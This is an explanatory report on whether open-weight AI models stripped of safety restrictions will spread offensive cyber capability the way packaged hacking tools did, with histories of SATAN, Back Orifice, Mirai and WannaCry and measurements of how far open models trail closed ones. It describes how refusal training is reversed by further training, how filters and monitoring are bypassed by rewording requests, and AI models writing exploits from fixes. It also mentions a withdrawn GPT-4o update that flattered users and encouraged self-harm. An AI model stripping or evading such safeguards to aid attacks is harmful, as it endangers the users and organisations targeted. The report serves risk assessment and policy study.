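# Open-weight AI models without safety restrictions and the spread of offensive cyber capability, compared with the spread of basic hacking tools

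## What open weights, safety restrictions and script kiddies are

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download and modify the model, and anyone with enough hardware can run it without the developer's permission or knowledge. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through a service the developer controls, such as a chatbot website. AI models can now find flaws in software and write code that attacks them. Developers restrict that ability in their closed models, but people who download an open-weight model can remove its restrictions. Some security specialists expect these unrestricted models to resemble the packaged hacking tools that, from the 1990s on, let people with little skill break into computers.

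### Weights and access

A language model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that combines them with whatever the user types. To train the model, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Everything the trained model can do, from translating a letter to spotting an error in a program, depends on those weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of producing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the weights costs about as much as copying any other large file.

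"Open-weight" is more accurate than the common label "open source" for most downloadable models, because their developers withhold the training data and training code. Access to models ranges from closed to open. Some models are used only inside the company that developed them. Others are available through an app, or through a connection that lets programmers send requests from their own software. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are more open, and the few most open releases also include the training data and code.

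*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the important boundary at the download. Before a model is downloaded, its developer can update filters, watch for misuse, cut off a customer or shut the system down. Afterwards, the developer can do none of these things to copies that other people hold. A company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it cannot undo the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this irreversibility as one of the defining features of the subject.

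### Refusal training and deployment safeguards

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The developer trains it on such requests paired with refusals, which adjusts the model's weights until it tends to refuse. This adds no separate safety component to the file, and a freshly downloaded model still declines much of what it declined on its developer's servers. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which can undo the adjustment. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a set of test results from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for people with that access.

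Deployment safeguards surround a hosted model and are not in the weights. They include filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of misuse across an account, identity checks, bans, and the power to withdraw a model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a withdrawal. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, but they run as separate programs on the user's own machine, and the user can switch them off.

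Suppose someone asks a model for code to break into a hospital's server. With a closed model, refusal training may stop the request. If clever wording gets past that, a filter may block the answer, and if the filter misses it, monitoring may flag the account. A downloaded model has only its refusal training, and the person can keep rephrasing the request without anyone monitoring the attempts.

Closed models put several obstacles in an attacker's way where open models put few, but those obstacles are imperfect. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, an article from a security news outlet, describes an attacker who gave closed models vague, low-skill instructions and had them research exposed services, write attack code and harvest data. The attacker only had to frame the requests in the right way. Misuse is hard to block partly because attack and defence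 draw on the same knowledge, as Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) points out. A company that wants its own code checked for flaws and an intruder who wants a way into that code can make the same request, word for word.

An unrestricted model is an open-weight model that was released without working refusals or has since lost them. Such models are easy to find. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 that were tagged as having their safety restrictions removed. That count depends on uploaders' own labels, and a model that refuses nothing may still be bad at hacking.

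### Why people publish weights

Most reasons for publishing weights have nothing to do with crime. One is privacy, because a hospital or law firm can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records or client files to an outside company. The model can also run where there is no reliable internet connection.

Cost is another. A small company can build on a model that it could never have afforded to train, and open-weight models tend to be cheap to use even when somebody else hosts them. On security tasks that both models solved every time, the UK AI Security Institute worked out a price of $12.50 per task for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. (Attackers pay the same low price, of course.)

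Researchers need weights because some work on how models function internally is impossible through a chat window. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with letting outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier (the highest capability any released model has reached at a given date). Open weights also let people adapt a model to languages and trades that large companies neglect.

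Independence from suppliers matters to governments as well as businesses. A provider can change or retire a closed model while customers are relying on it, but customers who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using the same version. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists spreading power and reducing single points of failure among the benefits of open weights.

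The argument that open weights help defenders is the most contested. Tse and colleagues argue that security teams can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own systems to look for flaws or respond to a break-in, without waiting on a few closed providers. Zhang doubts that this settles the matter, because an attacker needs to succeed only once while a defender must cover every route, and defenders have more reason to hesitate before trusting an unreliable tool inside an important system. Zhang also cites early polling in which experts leaned toward attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

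Tse and colleagues also cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. The original is narrower. It says so of models "not capable enough to be dangerous", and adds that the answer depends on how much risk the people deciding will accept. For models that are good at hacking, that leaves the question open. (One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.ai, publishes such models itself.)

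### Flaws, fixes and the patch gap

Web pages can contain small programs that the browser runs. Suppose a programming mistake in the browser lets one of these programs write to parts of the computer's memory that it should never touch. The mistake is a vulnerability, and code that uses it to run an attacker's software on a visitor's laptop is an exploit. The browser maker's correction is a fix, or patch. A flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about, and so can't fix, is called a zero-day.

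A security fix protects only the people who have installed it, and once it is public, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out what the flaw was. The time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it is called the patch gap. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) examined 18 fixes to the Firefox browser, whose source code is public. The median fix was public for 19 days before the release that contained it, and users still had to restart the browser after that.

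Firefox is close to the best case, since it downloads updates by itself. On Windows computers under one managed update service, a fix typically takes seven days to go out to 90 percent of machines, and the forced restart comes on day 11. Fixes can take much longer to reach factory controllers and medical devices.

For years the gap was tolerable because working back from a fix to an exploit was slow and took specialist skill. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which attackers needed a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities. AI models have started to shorten that delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's measurements, includes an October 2026 result in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working exploits from Firefox fixes that users had not yet received, for about $1,000 each.

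### The stages of an attack

An exploit is only part of an attack. The attacker has to find a way in, gain control of a machine, spread to other machines, and profit.

The attacker looks for a way in by scanning a company's systems for outdated software or reading staff profiles online to see who might open a convincing email. Gaining control may take an exploit or only a guessable password. NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, counts misused features and user mistakes as weaknesses alongside flaws in the code. Once inside, the attacker looks for an administrator's account, which gives access to more machines. The attacker might then profit by selling stolen data, redirecting payments, or encrypting the company's files and demanding a ransom, though some attackers want publicity or disruption instead of money. The white paper's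 own four stages are survey, delivery, breach and affect. The first two cover the search for a way in, and the last covers both spread and profit. A persistent attacker repeats the sequence several times.

The stages of an attack matter when judging any tool, AI or not. If software writes an exploit, somebody still has to choose the target, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

### Script kiddies

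"Script kiddie" is derogatory slang, dating from the late 1980s, for an attacker who runs tools made by others without understanding how they work. The essay on Schneier on Security, which first appeared in The Guardian, explains the term by distinguishing skill from ability. In 1998, seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The claim involved some bravado, but their ability depended on their skill. Script kiddies had the ability without the skill, and the number of potential attackers grew as the tools spread.

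The essay also raises the concern that people who get a harmful ability from a tool skip the long training that might have given them a professional ethic. Doctors know how to poison people but seldom do, supposedly because their training gives them such an ethic along with the knowledge. This is plausible, but the essay supports it with analogies and no data.

Skilled attackers use the same tools. The NCSC white paper distinguishes bespoke capability, which specialists build for a purpose, from commodity capability, which is openly available and fairly simple to use. Attackers of every level tend to try commodity tools first because so many organisations neglect basic precautions. Bespoke techniques usually become commodity ones once discovered, sometimes within days. This kind of packaging was well established before anyone used a language model.

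### The claim and its links

This report examines the claim that unrestricted models will spread skilled attacks the way packaged tools spread simple ones. Schneier on Security predicts that open models will be "passed around from person to person, like script kiddie hacker tools". George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, went further at a conference in November 2026, saying that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". His company sells protection against this threat, and both statements go beyond what measurements support, since open-weight models still test several months behind closed ones in hacking. Risky Business makes the more modest claim that ordinary hacking no longer requires a frontier model, which is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on open models catching up.

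In any version, the claim depends on a chain of six links:

1. Offensive capability that appears in closed frontier models later reaches open-weight ones.
2. It shrinks into models that run on hardware an ordinary person can afford.
3. The restrictions come off.
4. Copies persist, whatever the developer or the hosting site does later.
5. Unskilled people use the models and succeed at attacks they could not have carried out before.
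6. Harm follows, beyond what attackers would have done anyway.

Some links matter more than others. If capability stays in very large models, that excludes home users but not well-funded criminals. Tse and colleagues think the misuse risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from groups that can pay for the computing and expertise. Removing restrictions is less of a barrier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users will lack the skill or incentive to do it themselves. But one capable person can do it once and share the resulting model, in the same way that script kiddies got their tools.

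The last two links have to be judged against what people could already do. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person achieves with a tool than with what was already available. A related term, "marginal risk", means the danger a release adds to a world that already contains other models and tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a series of releases, each with a small marginal risk, can together create a large one.

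Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, describes a case relevant to uplift. Criminals had left the control panels of their AI hacking software open to the internet, and researchers who came across the panels could read the criminals' instructions. Some were as short as "fetch credit cards". The software did find credit cards, though about 90 percent of its attempts failed and each successful break-in cost roughly $50. The criminals plainly knew very little. But Sanabria doubts that they could have set up a model on their own machines, so the case is much better evidence for the fifth link than for the earlier ones.

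It is also unclear how far harm grows with the number of attackers. A reader who commented under the Schneier essay argued that the number hardly matters, because a defence that stops one script kiddie stops them all. That is right if they all run the same tool against a target that has defences. Sanabria's account of the 2016 breach of Uber suggests that many targets have very few defences. Two criminals paid a programmer for a script that tested leaked passwords, and it gave them more than 100,000 that worked. They had used only the ones for Uber and one other company when the police caught them.

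## How automated attack tools reached unskilled users

Attack tools have spread in much the same way since the 1990s. Someone with a rare skill writes a program, the program circulates, and people without the skill run it. The criminals who broke into Uber, for example, had bought their password-testing script from a programmer. Unskilled users have carried out many attacks, but most have been nuisances, such as taking a website offline for a few hours. Serious harm has been rarer, and the worst of it came from states that used a leaked tool.

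### SATAN

At the start of the 1990s, people who knew how intruders got into computers rarely wrote it down. Dan Farmer saw reports of real break-ins while working at CERT, an American centre that ran a hotline for security emergencies. He said in Farrow's *Interview with Dan Farmer* (2014) that he could find nobody with information on how attackers got in, so he wrote up all the methods he could think of. He and Wietse Venema, a Dutch programmer, published their joint version in 1993 as *Improving the Security of Your Site by Breaking Into it*.

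Their next project, SATAN (the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), turned part of that knowledge into software. It examined the services a computer offered to the network, checked them for about a dozen well-known weaknesses and pointed the user to fixes. It ran in a web browser, which was new at the time, and could go on to examine computers the user had never named. It did not break into computers. In a statement about the program, Venema and Farmer wrote that intruders already had more capable tools, and that the two of them also had such tools but did not intend to give them away.

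When the two announced that anyone would be able to download SATAN from April 1995, some experts predicted disaster. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), a newsletter article, collects their warnings. An analyst at the research firm Dataquest compared the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles to 5,000 addresses". Donn Parker, a veteran security consultant, thought the internet was about to be "completely wrecked". Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, fired him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired*. (Farmer remembers the company offering him several ways to keep his job, all of which he refused.)

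People downloaded more than 10,000 copies of SATAN within a few weeks, and the internet kept working. A month after the release, Parker conceded that his predictions had not come true, though he thought they eventually would. A free-speech organisation sponsored the newsletter that reports this, so the newsletter may be biased towards this account, but there is no record of a wave of SATAN break-ins to contradict it.

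CERT's *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), an advisory published two days before the tool's release, assessed the risk more accurately. CERT's staff, whom Farmer and Venema had let examine an early version, pointed out that the flaws SATAN looked for were old, and that an easy tool for finding them mainly raised the danger to sites that had not fixed them. They also listed the flaws and told administrators what to do about each.

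SATAN's creators had hoped that the program would shame administrators into fixing their systems, but many did not fix them. Late in 1996, Farmer checked about 2,200 systems. *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (1996) reports that nearly two-thirds of the prominent sites had serious potential flaws, about twice the rate among systems he picked at random. *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack* (Garfinkel, 1996) breaks that down into 31 percent highly vulnerable and 34 percent somewhat vulnerable. Farmer did not claim statistical rigour, and he had no figures from before SATAN for comparison. Still, the survey makes it hard to argue that the release had secured the web. Nobody withdrew SATAN, but its list of flaws went out of date and newer scanners replaced it.

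### Back Orifice

SATAN found weaknesses, but users had to break in themselves. Back Orifice, which a hacker group called the Cult of the Dead Cow released in August 1998, let users control someone else's Windows computer. They could read stored passwords, watch the screen, record typing and copy files without knowing how to write a program that hides on the machine and obeys remote commands. Cult of the Dead Cow (1998) counted at least 35,000 downloads in the first five days.

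Microsoft's *Information on the "Back Orifice" Program* (1998) told customers they had little to fear. The program used no flaw in Windows, so an attacker had to trick the victim into installing it. The attacker also needed the computer's network address and a direct connection to the computer, which a well-configured firewall would block. The Cult of the Dead Cow replied that people installed programs from strangers all the time, and that Back Orifice could search ranges of addresses for copies of itself.

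Microsoft was right about what an attack required but underestimated how easily attackers would meet those requirements. Within weeks, add-ons could hide Back Orifice inside almost any other program. One supposed removal tool, BoSniffer, was Back Orifice under another name. By 10 September, the security company ISS was reporting a rise in compromised machines, many of which automatically posted notices of their presence in a public chat channel. ISS's *Windows Backdoors Update* (1998) also mentions more than fifty emails from people asking for help with Back Orifice or a similar program, NetBus. NetBus was older, but ISS had not seen attackers use it widely until then.

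Fifty emails are very few compared with 35,000 downloads, and ISS sold software that detected Back Orifice. No reliable count of victims exists. Having a stranger read their passwords and watch their screen was worse than a nuisance for a victim, but nothing like the collapse that people had predicted for SATAN occurred. Security tools could soon detect and remove the original program, which did not run on Windows NT, the version that many businesses used. The group responded in July 1999 with Back Orifice 2000, which ran on NT, and Microsoft (1999) worked with antivirus companies in response.

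### The February 2000 attacks

A denial-of-service attack sends a website so much traffic that it can no longer answer real visitors. Flooding a large site takes many computers, and coordinating them once took programming skill. In 1999 several free tools automated the coordination, among them Trinoo, Tribe Flood Network and Stacheldraht. *Testimony of Michael A. Vatis* (2000), given to Congress when Vatis headed the FBI's centre for protecting infrastructure, explains the design. The attacker first breaks into other people's computers and installs software on them. A few of these machines then pass the attacker's orders to the rest, which all flood the target at once. Security specialists call such a network of hijacked machines a botnet.

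Defenders knew about the tools months beforehand. CERT described them in November 1999, and the FBI warned the public in December. On 30 December the FBI also took the unusual step of publishing a program that detected them, which people downloaded tens of thousands of times. USENIX's *DDoS attack tool timeline* describes a scan of the University of Washington's network that month, which found three hijacked machines that led investigators to a network of more than 100. But the websites most at risk could do little with the warnings, because the hijacked machines belonged to other people.

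Between 7 and 15 February 2000, a Montreal teenager who called himself Mafiaboy repeatedly took down the sites of Amazon, CNN, Dell, eBay and Yahoo. A police witness testified at his sentencing hearing that the attacks totalled almost 16 hours over five days (InfoSec News, *Witnesses*, 2001). The longest lasted more than five hours. The attack on CNN also disrupted more than 1,200 other sites that CNN hosted, according to IT World Canada.

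Accounts differ on how much skill Mafiaboy had. A Canadian police officer quoted in CBS News' *Canadian Teen Charged In Web Attacks* said he "wasn't that good". A security specialist in the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker Case Arrest Belies Real Challenge, Experts Say* rated his sophistication as "nil". Genosko's *The Case of 'Mafiaboy' and the Rhetorical Limits of Hacktivism* describes him as a non-programmer who used a kit somebody else had written. But InternetNews' *Mafiaboy*, which includes an interview with him as an adult under his real name, Michael Calce, maintains that he had to write his own tools for the attacks. The court evidence favours the view that he used somebody else's software. Two witnesses testified that he had ignored a warning on the software that using it on the public internet was illegal, and he is unlikely to have written that warning himself.

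Estimates of the cost differ more widely. The Yankee Group, a market research firm, put the damage from that month's attacks at about $1.2 billion, while the prosecutor at the trial put it at roughly $7.5 million. The larger figure covers the whole industry, and analysts often produce such estimates quickly after a famous incident. The attacks involved no theft, and the sites came back within hours. Police caught Mafiaboy because he carelessly boasted in chat rooms and left traces on the computers he used, and a court sentenced him to eight months in youth detention. A more careful person using the same download would have been harder to catch.

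### Worm generators, exploit libraries and protest tools

A year later, in February 2001, a 20-year-old in the Netherlands named Jan de Wit released the Anna Kournikova worm with even less work. He used a worm generator, a program by an Argentine author that wrote a worm from options the user picked. The worm arrived as an email attachment disguised as a picture of the tennis player, and opening it sent the same message to everyone in the victim's address book. It clogged mail systems around the world but destroyed no files. The FBI gave a Dutch court a damage figure of only $166,000. De Wit turned himself in and received 150 hours of community service.

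Metasploit, which the American security researcher H. D. Moore released in 2003, packaged the much more demanding skill of using software exploits. Published exploits had usually been separate programs that were often fragile and worked in different ways. Metasploit put them into one library with a common set of controls, so that a user could choose an exploit and, separately, what it should do on the victim's machine. Its main legitimate users are penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. Criminals and state hackers use it too, but no one shut it down. The security company Rapid7 bought it in 2009 and still maintains it, and defenders rely on it to check whether a fix has worked.

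Metasploit raises the question of whether public exploit code increases attacks. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraș searched records from 11 million Windows computers for attacks on flaws that had not yet been disclosed. These attacks typically lasted about ten months before disclosure and usually targeted few victims. Once a flaw became public, the number of attacks on it rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Disclosure releases a description of the flaw, usually a fix, and sometimes working code, so the study cannot show how much of the rise was due to the code.

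In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Allodi and Massacci compared flaws that attackers had used with similar ones that they had not. Public demonstration code was a better sign of real attacks than the flaw's official severity score, and an exploit for sale on criminal markets was a better sign still. Some of this correlation must arise because people write exploits for the flaws most worth attacking. The finding on criminal markets also suggests that attackers prefer a packaged product to demonstration code. Overall, the evidence suggests that attacks multiply after a flaw is made public and that public code probably contributes, but nobody has measured the code's separate effect well.

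The simplest tool of the period, LOIC (Low Orbit Ion Cannon), needed no exploit. It was a free program for testing how much traffic a server could take, and the user only had to type in an address and press a button. In December 2010, supporters of the activist movement Anonymous used it to flood the websites of Visa, MasterCard and PayPal with traffic, because the companies had stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks. Volunteers could also give the organisers control of their copy and leave it running. The companies' public websites went down or slowed for hours, but card payments mostly continued.

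The volunteers probably mattered less than they thought. Parmy Olson's book *We Are Anonymous* (2012) attributes most of the traffic to botnets belonging to a couple of participants. Many volunteers also did not know that LOIC left their IP addresses visible, and US prosecutors charged 14 people over the attack on PayPal. A tool can let people launch an attack without understanding how it works, but still leave them exposed in ways that a skilled attacker would have avoided.

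### Attacks for rent

From the mid-2000s, criminals increasingly rented tools instead of passing them around. An exploit kit ran on a web server, checked each visitor's browser and add-ons for known flaws, and installed the customer's malicious program if it found one. The kit's author kept the exploits current, so customers only had to bring in visitors. Blackhole, the best-known kit, appeared in 2010 and cost about $1,500 a year. Its customers were mostly career criminals who used it to steal bank logins. Blackhole faded quickly after Russian police arrested its author in 2013, but its customers moved to rival kits. The trade shrank only later in the decade, as browsers began to update themselves and dropped the add-ons the kits exploited.

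Paid denial-of-service services, known as booters, were even easier to use. A subscriber pays a few tens of dollars a month and enters a target on a website. Professional Security reports that the largest booter was carrying out 30,000 to 50,000 attacks a day, and that players of online games commonly used booters to retaliate against each other. *DDoS Marketplace Shut Down After Europol Operation* (Kelly) reports that Webstresser, which police closed in April 2018, had more than 136,000 registered users. Europol estimated that it was behind more than four million attacks (Sophos, 2018). No other case in this history gave so many plainly unskilled people access to an attack tool. Most of their attacks were petty, though an attack meant for one player can also knock out other people's connections.

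The best evidence on the effect of police action also comes from booters. Most booter attacks bounce traffic off badly configured servers belonging to third parties. Researchers, mostly at Cambridge, ran a median of 65 decoy servers that looked suitable for this and recorded attempts to use them in attacks. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of this data to test whether the number of attacks changed after each arrest, sentence or closure.

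Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on attacks. Closing a single booter reduced them only briefly, but broader action had a longer effect. In 2016, Hack Forums closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks fell for 13 weeks. An FBI-led operation in December 2018 combined arrests with the seizure of many sites and cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks. Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements telling would-be customers that booters were illegal. This cheap measure also seemed to work, as growth in attacks on British targets levelled off while American numbers kept rising.

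Collier and colleagues also suggest targeting the people who run a booter's servers. A booter has few such people, and they need moderate technical skill for work that is dull and carries little status, so replacing them may be harder than replacing a website.

Later operations had less effect. *Taking Down Booters*, a summary by Cambridge researchers on Light Blue Touchpaper, covers two waves of seizures. After the first, in December 2022, attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, but they recovered in about six weeks and in some datasets exceeded their old level. The second, in May 2023, had almost no measurable effect, and the two major booters survived both. Police had also set up fake booters, which the researchers think may deter people by making them wonder who runs the next site they sign up to. With rented tools, police at least had something to seize, whereas a program on thousands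 of private computers has no server to close and no subscriber list.

### Mirai

Mirai was a new botnet whose code was released publicly. It infected home routers, security cameras and video recorders, many of which still had the manufacturer's default password. The code automated the skilled work of finding these devices across the whole internet, trying a list of 62 logins and installing itself on many kinds of hardware. Earlier malware had also guessed logins, but it used a shorter list and was slower than Mirai.

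In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017), Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked Mirai for seven months. They monitored a block of 4.7 million internet addresses for its scans, which had an unusual fingerprint, and collected more than 1,000 samples of the software. On 1 August 2016, Mirai infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The total settled between 200,000 and 300,000. Each device had little computing power, but in September they hit the website of security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, 35 times the site's average attack.

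Mirai's original operators carried out that attack. On 30 September someone posted the source code on Hack Forums, and copies multiplied. Antonakakis and colleagues later found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure, although they could not prove that each had a different owner. Between late September and February the botnets launched 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets, many of them game servers.

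The most famous attack came from one of the copycat botnets, which on 21 October flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. Samples from this botnet showed no sign that its operators had improved the software over time, yet it became the largest by the researchers' measure. The researchers suspect that the attackers were targeting the PlayStation network, which used Dyn, and disrupted the other sites by accident. If so, an attack on a gaming network with borrowed code interrupted a good part of the American web for a day.

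The copycats who ran Mirai's published code divided up the existing pool of weak devices. Mirai removed rival infections from the machines it took over, and the operators also attacked each other. Of 93 groups of control servers identified from the attack commands, 26 were targets of Mirai attacks. The total number of infected devices stayed roughly level until late November, when one operator added an exploit for a flaw in home routers, which took more skill than running the published code. Infections then jumped to a peak of 600,000, and customers of the German provider Deutsche Telekom lost their connections.

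Deutsche Telekom quickly updated its customers' routers remotely. Other networks apparently acted too, since infections at Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5 percent, and by the end of February 2017 only about 100,000 devices remained infected worldwide. Police arrested the suspected Deutsche Telekom attacker that month and later caught Mirai's creators, but the code stayed in use. *Tracking Mirai variants* (2018) developed a method for sorting the variants by their settings and password lists. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Fortinet traced four of the newer botnets, named Wicked, Sora, Owari and Omni, to a single author, so a count of variants overstates the number of people involved.

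### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) secretly developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It needed no action from the victim, which made it far more valuable than anything in a worm generator. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue along with other stolen NSA tools, so anyone could download them.

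On 12 May somebody combined it with ransomware, software that encrypts files and demands payment to unlock them. The result, WannaCry, spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least a third of England's NHS trusts, which run the country's hospitals, and NHS England estimated that they cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. The worm slowed within hours because a British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, registered a web address that it checked before running. New copies shut down if they could reach that address.

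WannaCry looked amateurish in places. The shutdown check made it easy to stop, and ransom payments came to only about $140,000. But the American and British governments attributed it to North Korea, a state with experienced hackers. Six weeks later Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue in NotPetya, which was disguised as ransomware but destroyed data. It started in Ukraine, spread to multinational companies such as the shipping firm Maersk, and cost an estimated $10 billion. NotPetya could steal passwords from one machine and use them on the next, so it reached many computers that were patched against EternalBlue.

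Ordinary criminals also used the exploit, some of them before North Korea did. By early May they were installing software that used the processors of unpatched machines to generate cryptocurrency. Owners noticed at most a slow computer. Criminals kept using EternalBlue for years on machines whose owners had never installed the March 2017 fix.

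## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Most recent estimates put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. Offensive capability in AI models usually spreads more gradually than EternalBlue, a secret NSA exploit that a single leak made free to download. One company releases a closed model that is unusually good at hacking, other companies improve their own models over the following months, and eventually one of them publishes the weights of a model that is about as good. This lag gives defenders a head start, much as Microsoft's fix did in the month before EternalBlue leaked.

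### Calculating the lag

The usual calculation starts with an open-weight model that came out on date D and its score on some test. T is the earliest date on which any closed model reached that score or a higher one, and

lag = D − T

An open-weight model's lag behind closed models can depend on the test. The Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On short hacking tasks, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found it about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February, 131 days (just over four months) earlier. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out on 24 November 2025, 204 days (nearly seven months) before GLM-5.2.

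D should be the date the weights can be downloaded, since some companies offer a model through their own service for weeks before then. Estimates also differ depending on whether they count back from the release or from the present day. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does both for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. When its weights came out on 4 November 2026, it matched the general ability of a closed model from 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, so the gap counted from that day was 93 days.

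### The UK institute's July 2026 study

AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models on two kinds of test. It considered these two most likely to be the leading open-weight models.

Each short task tests a particular skill, such as finding a flaw, working out what a compiled program does, attacking a website or breaking weak encryption. AISI has 96 of these tasks and used 70 so that it could include older models in the comparison. It grades them by who could normally solve them. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 a practitioner with three to ten, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

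At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The top level had only eight expert tasks, too few to prove much, but the same closed models were the closest matches when AISI used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each.

For the long attacks, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with flaws for the attacker to find. The range it describes in most detail, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and has to plan and carry out a 32-step attack without help. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

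GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore trailed the best closed models on this range by at least about seven months, and probably longer. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months excludes that result.

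AISI had found lags of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by two or three months. The July study was the first AISI published on the question, so outsiders can't easily check the earlier figure.

AISI acknowledges several limits to its study. It tested only a few ranges and treats the seven-month result as weaker evidence than the four-month one. The ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. When a model stalled, AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

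The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all predated April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in three of ten runs and GPT-5.5 in two. No earlier model had completed all 32. AISI warned that its July result did not predict whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

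### Other estimates

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 at about the same time. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, which matches the British result for short tasks. It puts the model's overall ability level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. GLM-5.2 therefore trails closed models by about four months in hacking and six months overall.

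CAISI combined several benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) with a method that psychologists developed for comparing students who sit exams. It gives each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model's chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On the scale in its charts, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would solve it ten times out of eleven if it had 400 more points. The hacking score comes from four benchmarks. One, ExploitBench, tests whether models can write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Another, CTF-Archive, has 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

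GLM-5, the open-weight model that Z.ai released in February 2026, trailed the closed frontier in hacking ability by 5.7 months, according to a 2026 study by Lyptus. The study measured ability by the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) had already applied this measure to hacking. Lyptus used seven existing benchmarks and a new set of 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates. The best closed models of early 2026 had a horizon of 3.2 hours.

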